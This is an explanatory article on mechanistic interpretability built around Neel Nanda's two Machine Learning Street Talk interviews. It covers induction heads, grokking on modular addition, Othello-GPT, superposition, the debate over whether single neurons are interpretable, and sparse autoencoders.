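# Neel Nanda's Machine Learning Street Talk interviews on mechanistic interpretability

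## The two interviews and the ideas they assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. It involves examining the network's internal numbers, not only its behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads research on it at Google DeepMind, has given two long interviews on the subject to Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast hosted by Tim Scarfe. The first came out on 18 June 2023 and lasts 4 hours 10 minutes. The second came out on 7 December 2024 and lasts 3 hours 42 minutes. There seems to have been no third interview, since no later title in MLST's episode list up to 2 November 2026 includes Nanda's name.

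Both conversations start outdoors and then move to a studio. In the 2023 interview, the walk and some questions from the show's Discord server take up the first 21 minutes, according to the timed contents in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Neel Nanda* (2023). The studio part covers grokking (a network's delayed jump from memorising its training examples to solving unseen ones), whether language models learn a model of the world, and how they learn from the text in a prompt. The two longest segments, about fifty minutes each, cover the risks of superintelligence and superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The 2024 episode is narrower. About half of it covers sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a model's internal numbers as sums of a few learned directions. Most of the rest covers circuits, activation patching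 and ways of steering a model's behaviour.

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, did several research internships and then joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah on reverse-engineering language models. When he recorded an interview in early 2023 for AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, he was working independently and about to join DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had expected to be an individual researcher there, but the team's lead stepped down a few months after he joined and he ended up leading the team "by accident".

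### Why a trained network needs reverse-engineering

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so somebody can usually explain what each line is for, but nobody writes the inner workings of a neural network. Engineers choose an architecture and a training objective, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers, in a large language model) a little at a time to improve its predictions. The finished network may translate French or write software, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how the weights make this possible.

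Nanda usually compares a neural network to a compiled program. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions, dropping the comments and most of the names. A reverse engineer starts from the instructions and tries to recover something like the source. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk to a safety workshop, Nanda (2024) said the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms people could understand, though nothing in training rewards making those algorithms legible.

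The comparison assumes that a network contains a readable algorithm to recover. Whether it does is an empirical question, since a network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code. Nanda conceded in the same talk that the hypothesis is very hard to falsify, because a failed attempt may only mean that the researchers weren't good enough. He also expected large models to contain many messy heuristics alongside any clean algorithms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) later announced his team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly practical safety problems.

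### Inside a transformer

These networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. It starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads from these lists and adds to them, and the running lists are called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the list at each position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Since layers only add to the stream, a researcher can skip the last several layers and apply the final step early. Nanda said on AXRP that the result is often a decent guess at the final answer.

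An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input, such as the 4,000 values that a layer of 4,000 neurons produces at the word "Tower". Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives the example "this text is Python code" and admits that the idea is fuzzy. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving the milk.

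Transformer layers come in two sorts. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") contain the neurons and process each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, a head computes

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j.$$

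The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query of the current position, and $W_K x_j$ is the key of an earlier one. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is large when the query and key align, and the softmax makes the weights for each position add up to one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ then determine what the head copies to the current position. For example, in a numbered list, a head at the start of a new line can attend to the "5" that began the previous line, which makes "6" easy to predict.

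Plots of attention weights are easy to misread. By the tenth layer, the residual stream at the word "the" may hold information that earlier heads moved there and that has little to do with "the". Heads with nothing to contribute also tend to put their weight on the first token, because each head's weights must sum to one.

Researchers usually work on the assumption of linear representation, which holds that a model encodes each feature as a direction in the space of activations. In Nanda's example, the activation for "king" is roughly a "male" direction plus a "royalty" direction. This would be a natural format for a transformer to learn, because most of what a transformer does is add and multiply by matrices, and a later layer can read off a feature just by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. In 2024 Nanda thought it "extremely plausible" that the hypothesis is only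 partly true, though he had seen no evidence of important exceptions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) disputes the need to look for directions spread over many neurons, arguing that single neurons are interpretable units.

### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given property from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If a probe trained to tell French text from English does well on new text, the activations contain information about the language. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may not have found the property it was meant to find. In his 2024 talk, Nanda described work by Sam Marks in which a probe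 for a person's profession turned out to be picking up on gender. The researchers corrected this by deleting gender-related features.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Researchers replace an activation from one run with the matching activation from another and check whether the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". Researchers save an activation from the Colosseum run, then rerun the Eiffel Tower sentence with the saved activation swapped in at the matching place. If the output is now "Rome", the activation carried information that the model uses to produce its answer.

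Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a variant of this to score attention heads. They gave a model few-shot prompts, each with ten worked examples of a task followed by a new case, and averaged each head's activation over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so the prompt no longer showed what the task was, replaced one head's activation with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A head that scores well carries a compact encoding of the task, called a function vector.

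A large effect from patching is good evidence that a component matters, at least for the inputs tested. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network can compensate. When researchers disabled the heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name into a sentence, some heads that normally suppress that name suppressed it less, which offset part of the effect.

### The induction head

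Both MLST episodes discuss the induction head, a circuit that continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given "A B ... A", it predicts B. On AXRP, Nanda gives the example of a text that mentions James Bond and later reaches the word "James" again.

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. At the first "Bond", the earlier head attends to the previous token and records in Bond's residual stream that "James" came before. At the second "James", the later head, called the induction head, forms a query from "James". Its keys come from what the earlier head wrote, so the best match is the position of "Bond". The induction head attends there and copies "Bond" across, raising its logit. A single head could not do this, because before any attention the residual stream at "Bond" contains no information about neighbouring tokens. Induction heads therefore appear in two-layer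 attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper from Anthropic to which Nanda was a core contributor, defined the heads by behaviour. On a sequence of random tokens that repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and raises that token's logit. Random tokens matter here because nothing memorised in training can help to predict them. For a sequence of $s$ tokens repeated once, a common score is the average attention that a head pays to the right place:

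$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}.$$

Training would produce induction heads because they help the model predict repeated text. If a 30-token passage repeats and the model recognises it after five tokens, the other 25 become easy to predict. Actual heads do not follow the textbook version exactly. A lone "James" is weak evidence for "Bond", since a comma might follow instead, and Nanda reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the circuit did much better when it could match several recent tokens and not only the last. He had also come across induction heads that match a word in an English sentence with its place in a French translation.

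### The 2022 claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads, in these looser forms, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss (the model's prediction error) between the 50th and 500th tokens.

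They studied 34 transformers throughout training. In a narrow window early on, induction heads form and the gap widens sharply, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. When they altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the preceding token, which lets a single head perform induction alone, one-layer models became much better at in-context learning. The bump, the formation of the heads and the improvement all shifted together to a different point in training. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced the gap. For large models they had only correlations, and they rated their evidence for "most" as medium. Nanda told AXRP that the last of their six arguments, which extrapolates from small models to large ones, was "kind of cheating", though he thought it correct. According to the notes to the June 2023 episode, he said that induction heads seem crucial for in-context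 learning to emerge.

Most people, however, use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For a while the claim seemed to hold in this sense too. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%.

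Yin and Steinhardt found that experiments that disable induction heads are confounded because they also disable some heads with fairly high function-vector scores. Across 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters dropped no more than when they disabled heads at random. Accuracy still dropped substantially when they disabled function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank with scale.

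So the original result largely holds for the quantity that Olsson and colleagues measured, but it does not explain few-shot learning in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found much the same division over contexts of 4,096 tokens. Disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did, while the damage from disabling induction heads grew with position in the text. Later work has also found that other heads contribute to copying. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the five heads that behave like induction heads account for only 60.8% of a model's gain from copying, and disabling the wider group of heads around them removes virtually all of it.

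In 2023, Nanda suspected that induction heads appear suddenly in training for much the same reasons that grokking occurs. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) have since offered a partial theory of how the heads emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they proved that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. Only three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence, and the time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

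Whether other abilities depend on that moment is a separate question. Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads begin as induction heads and turn into function-vector heads, never the reverse, and speculated that learning the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the other. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the dependence by training two models with a billion parameters each. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. On 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, such as naming a country's capital, it scored 19.5% against the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples,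 it did better, 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads formed anyway. Both models' scores are low and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but the results make it hard to believe that few-shot learning can develop only after the burst of induction heads. Some weaker induction heads did still form, so they may still play a smaller part in that development.

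## June 2023: grokking, Othello-GPT and superposition

Nanda and Scarfe spend under four minutes on grokking in the 2023 episode, but Nanda's research on it is one of his main reasons for optimism. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes, he cites his reverse-engineering of modular addition as a reason to think ambitious interpretability is possible. He adds that researchers have to start small and shouldn't assume their theories match reality.

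### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that sums wrap round to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%.

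Nanda worked out from the weights that the finished network adds by rotating around a circle. It uses a handful of frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. For each frequency, the embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into their sines and cosines. Write $\theta = w_k a$ and $\phi = w_k b$ for the two angles. The attention and MLP layers then multiply the sines and cosines together to get those of the combined angle, following the standard identities

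$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi, \qquad \sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi.$$

The output weights apply one more identity to get $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$, and add up the results over the frequencies:

$$\mathrm{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. For $c = 17$ the angle is $w_k \times 113 = 2\pi k$, a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would separate the right answer from the closest wrong one by only a tiny margin. At $k = 14$, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. But a wrong answer's score varies from one frequency to another. With five frequencies weighted equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

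Six frequencies stand out in the embedding, which is the number Nanda gave in his 2024 workshop talk, but the later parts of the network make significant use of only five ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). These numbers come from one trained network.

The best evidence for this account comes from replacing parts of the network with the formula. A sum of the five cosine terms explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and using that sum in place of the scores lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of what the network computes seems to be noise for this task. The fit is looser for individual neurons. Of the 512, 433 follow a simple formula in a single frequency, and the other 79 do so less closely.

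Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could use two measures to look for it at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its scores, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the network's error on its training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low only while the network relies on memorised answers.

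| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network has therefore built most of the rotation circuit well before its test accuracy jumps. The jump comes as it loses the memorised answers. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, probably drives both changes, because the rotation method solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay.

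These measures could not have forecast the jump, because nobody can compute them without first knowing the circuit the network ends up with. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also reports progress on the cause. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay, and from this correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised loses the ability when training continues on too few examples. Liu and colleagues found that they could induce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, and that it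 also happens on tasks that aren't algorithmic.

### Othello-GPT and world models

About 28 minutes of the 2023 episode are about what language models learn about the world their text describes. This is much less clear than in modular addition, which has a definite answer and obvious mathematics to look for. One view is that language models collect surface statistics, a long list of correlations that don't reflect whatever process produced the text. The other is that they build some internal model of that process.

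Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, which changes the trapped disc's colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares such as "C5", without any board, colours or rules, and was trained to predict the next move. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opens at C5 still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

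They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, got the error down to 1.7%.

The researchers tested whether Othello-GPT uses this information by adjusting its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Mismatches averaged 0.12 per case, against 2.68 with no adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have been recalling similar positions from training.

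*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the current player, reached 99.6% accuracy. With "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes had stayed below 80% and nonlinear probes below 99%. The earlier failure had looked like a problem for the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions.

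A black disc counts as "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. To recover its colour from this relative code, a probe must reverse its reading on every other move, which a linear probe cannot do. The relative code suits the task because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

The new probes made interventions much simpler. To change a square, the researchers added a multiple of its "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This worked about as well as the earlier method for flipping a disc (0.10 errors per case against 0.12) and better for erasing one (0.02 against 0.11). They also traced part of the computation. Heads in the first layer broadcast which squares have been played, and their output points nearly opposite to the "empty" direction. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

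Othello-GPT computes a board, and editing that board changes the moves it predicts, so correlations between moves don't adequately describe the network. This tells us less about language models in general, because Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and ordinary text comes with no complete record of the world to check a probe against. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout. The result evidently doesn't depend on one architecture, though this evidence is also limited to Othello.

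The internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything that Othello-GPT does, either. If the network first worked out the board and then the legal moves, the right moves should never appear at an earlier layer than the right board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through a game, the right moves often appear at an earlier layer, and more often as the game goes on. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move legal.

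They suggested that simple local rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and a growing share of them are legal moves. One such rule might combine "this square is empty" with "my discs surround it". They didn't isolate any of these rules, and editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in late games, with 0.112 errors per case compared with 1.988 without intervention. The network probably uses both local rules and its board representation, so the choice between surface statistics and a world model seems to be a false one.

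### Superposition

The researchers found the right units to work with in both studies, a few frequencies in one network and a set of directions for the squares in the other. Nobody has a list of such units for a large language model. Many neurons are unsuitable because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation for this has been superposition. According to the notes to the 2023 episode, Nanda considers superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field because it prevents researchers from breaking a model into parts they can study one at a time.

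Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks do this when the conditions are right. Their toy network takes a list $x$ of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h$, and tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If there are three features but only two dimensions, the network can place the three directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each feature adds −0.5 times its value to the readings of the other two.

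With $b = 0$, if only the first feature is active, the readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns these into the correct output, (1, 0, 0). If the first two are both active, the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), which become (0.5, 0.5, 0), so each active feature comes out at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel and every reading is 0.

The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each of the three is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active together in about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them. If each is active half the time, this rises to 57%, and the network does better to give two features a dimension each and drop the third.

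Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks behaved this way. A network with two dimensions and five features of differing importance kept only the two most important when all the features were always active. It stored four, in two opposite pairs, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, in a pentagon, at 90%. A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, because it can't remove the leakage between them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

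However, a network can represent some features in overlapping directions and still drop others. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate phase in which this happens, using the same toy network with equally important features.

Elhage and colleagues chose their features in advance and made them sparse, and they thought it very unclear how much of what they found would carry over to real networks. Even so, much of the field adopted superposition as its working explanation for polysemantic neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders to try to undo it.

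### The case for studying neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped produce the original evidence, which came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another example, a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says that if the network were storing the car there, something later in the network would have to read that combination of neurons, but nothing does.

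He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. If the original's neurons had been hard to interpret because there were too few of them, the new architecture should not have helped.

His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. He argues that many apparent mixtures are concepts that grew during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't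 contain "iy".

Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. That is a serious weakness, because a broad enough description can make almost any group of things count as one. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

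The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, published on 10 November 2026, is easier to test. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When an AI used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

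Random text is an easy comparison, and the descriptions work best where neurons fire most strongly. The paper also covers only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is a lot of neurons to follow for one token, even if each has a clear meaning.

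inneratom-ai also noted that Tigges and colleagues had left alone one group of neurons that is active on every token. Counting that group, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the paper's rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai had not run that check on Goodfire's model, and had yet to test the 90% claim.

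Other work supports Goodfire's general position. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

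Even if neurons were easy to interpret, that wouldn't rule out superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, which has only a few thousand dimensions in a model of Gemma's size. The vectors of 286,000 neurons can't all be perpendicular in that space, however easy each neuron is to interpret. So the Goodfire results help assess whether neurons are good units to study, but they don't show how much the features in the residual stream overlap.

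How well the results will transfer is also uncertain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thought that at least some of them would, but noted that nobody outside the leading labs can check their unpublished architectures. The post also notes that the field set out to explain and predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of texts for such tests matters. Early results for practical safety work are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

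## December 2024: sparse autoencoders and the tests that followed

If models store features in overlapping directions, researchers need a list of those directions to read the activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to produce that list automatically. Researchers train an SAE on a language model's activations, and it learns a large dictionary of directions that it uses to rebuild each activation. The segment on SAE architecture and mathematics in the December 2024 episode lasts 37 minutes, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's contents list.

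Researchers want directions that mean something to people, but nobody knows how to measure meaningfulness in a way a computer can optimise. SAEs optimise for sparsity instead. Nanda explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours in 2025. Most concepts matter a lot for a small share of text and not at all for the rest, whereas an arbitrary direction mixes many concepts and is slightly active nearly all the time, so rarely active directions are good candidates for concepts. He called this a "very important and weird logical leap", and it causes some of the method's problems.

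### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be an activation from the language model. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer list $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent, which is the name for an entry in the SAE's dictionary. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The dictionary is much longer than the activation, with anything from about 16,000 latents to over a million for activations of a few thousand numbers. Subtracting $b_{\text{dec}}$ removes what most activations have in common, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ adjusts how strong a signal each latent needs before it fires. Training minimises

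$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the values in $f$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. The directions must keep a length of one, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the values in $f$ smaller.

A small example has three latents in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, with $b_{\text{dec}}$ = (1, 1) and $b_{\text{enc}}$ = 0. For the activation (3, 1), the encoder subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get (2, 0). The dot products of (2, 0) with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving $f$ = (2, 0, 0). The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) and recovers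 (3, 1) exactly.

But $f$ = (3, 1, 1) would rebuild the activation just as well, since the three directions add up to zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.8 for the first answer and 2 for the second, so training favours the first, which has a single active latent.

Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers look at the passages where a latent fires most strongly and guess what the passages have in common, or get a language model to write a label.

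### Problems and repairs

The same example shows this penalty's best-known flaw, shrinkage. If the first latent's value drops from 2 to 1.8, the reconstruction error rises to 0.04 but the penalty falls to 0.72, so the total improves from 0.8 to 0.76. The penalty was meant to limit how many latents are active, but it depends on the size of their values, so a trained SAE will underestimate how strongly its latents are present.

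TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping only the $K$ largest values and setting the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), from Nanda's team, introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty is now $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. In the example, that is 0.4 whether the value is 2 or 1.8, so shrinking the value only adds error. The number of active latents doesn't change smoothly, which makes it hard to optimize with gradient descent, so the researchers had to use approximate gradients for the thresholds. Unlike TopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents on some tokens than on others.

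Penalising the count also has a drawback. It limits how often latents fire on average, so training can produce a few that fire on a large share of tokens, and people often can't make sense of these. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind largely eliminated them by adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate, which made reconstruction only slightly worse.

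Some latents have the opposite problem and never fire. Their ReLU output is always zero, and small changes to their weights don't change it, so gradient descent can't update those weights. Researchers usually address this by resetting these dead latents partway through training, or by initializing each latent's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction.

Choosing the dictionary's width is harder. With more latents, an SAE tends to split one concept into several. On 80,000 Hours, Nanda gave an example from an early Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model, where researchers found three latents for Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. One fired on digits, and another on strings that encode ordinary text. He hadn't expected such distinctions in so simple a model. Splitting can therefore be informative, but it also means no single width gives the definitive list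 of concepts.

In feature absorption, training for sparsity produces latents that don't match natural concepts. Suppose a model represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". On the word "elephant", an accurate SAE would use two latents. But an SAE can use just one by building "starts with E" into the elephant direction. The other latent then means "starts with E, but isn't elephant", and it may collect more exceptions in the same way. Anyone who relies on that latent to find words beginning with E will miss some. Similarly, an SAE with separate latents for Einstein and Feynman might absorb "male scientist" into each. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by training nested dictionaries. The smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so it needs the general concepts. Nanda thought this approach had helped substantially.

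### Gemma Scope

Training SAEs is expensive, and before August 2024 most of the work on larger models covered a single layer, often of a model that outsiders couldn't study. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for every layer and sublayer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for a few layers of the 27B version. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 SAEs if you count the versions at different levels of sparsity.

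Each SAE trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, less than the "about as much" Nanda later recalled. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site in one layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. Storing the data for up to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it once.

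To check the SAEs' quality, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became. Replacing the residual stream worsened predictions the most, probably because every later layer reads from it. Nobody knows how much worsening is acceptable for a given purpose, and there is no list of the model's true features to compare the SAEs' features with. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

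### Golden Gate Claude and entity recognition

Early enthusiasm for SAEs came largely from demonstrations. In May 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and released a version of the model with that latent amplified. Nanda recalled that this version's recipe for spaghetti and meatballs included a Golden Gate Bridge among the ingredients.

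Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure behind this kind of steering. Researchers run the encoder, fix the chosen latent's value at some number $\alpha$, and decode. They then add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so its errors don't affect the model. The net effect on the activation is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's direction. So at each token they push the activation along one direction until the latent reaches the chosen value. The model's behaviour showed that this direction affects what Claude writes about. It didn't show how many other latents would work as well, and Nanda later wondered whether a "Statue of Liberty Claude" might have been impossible.

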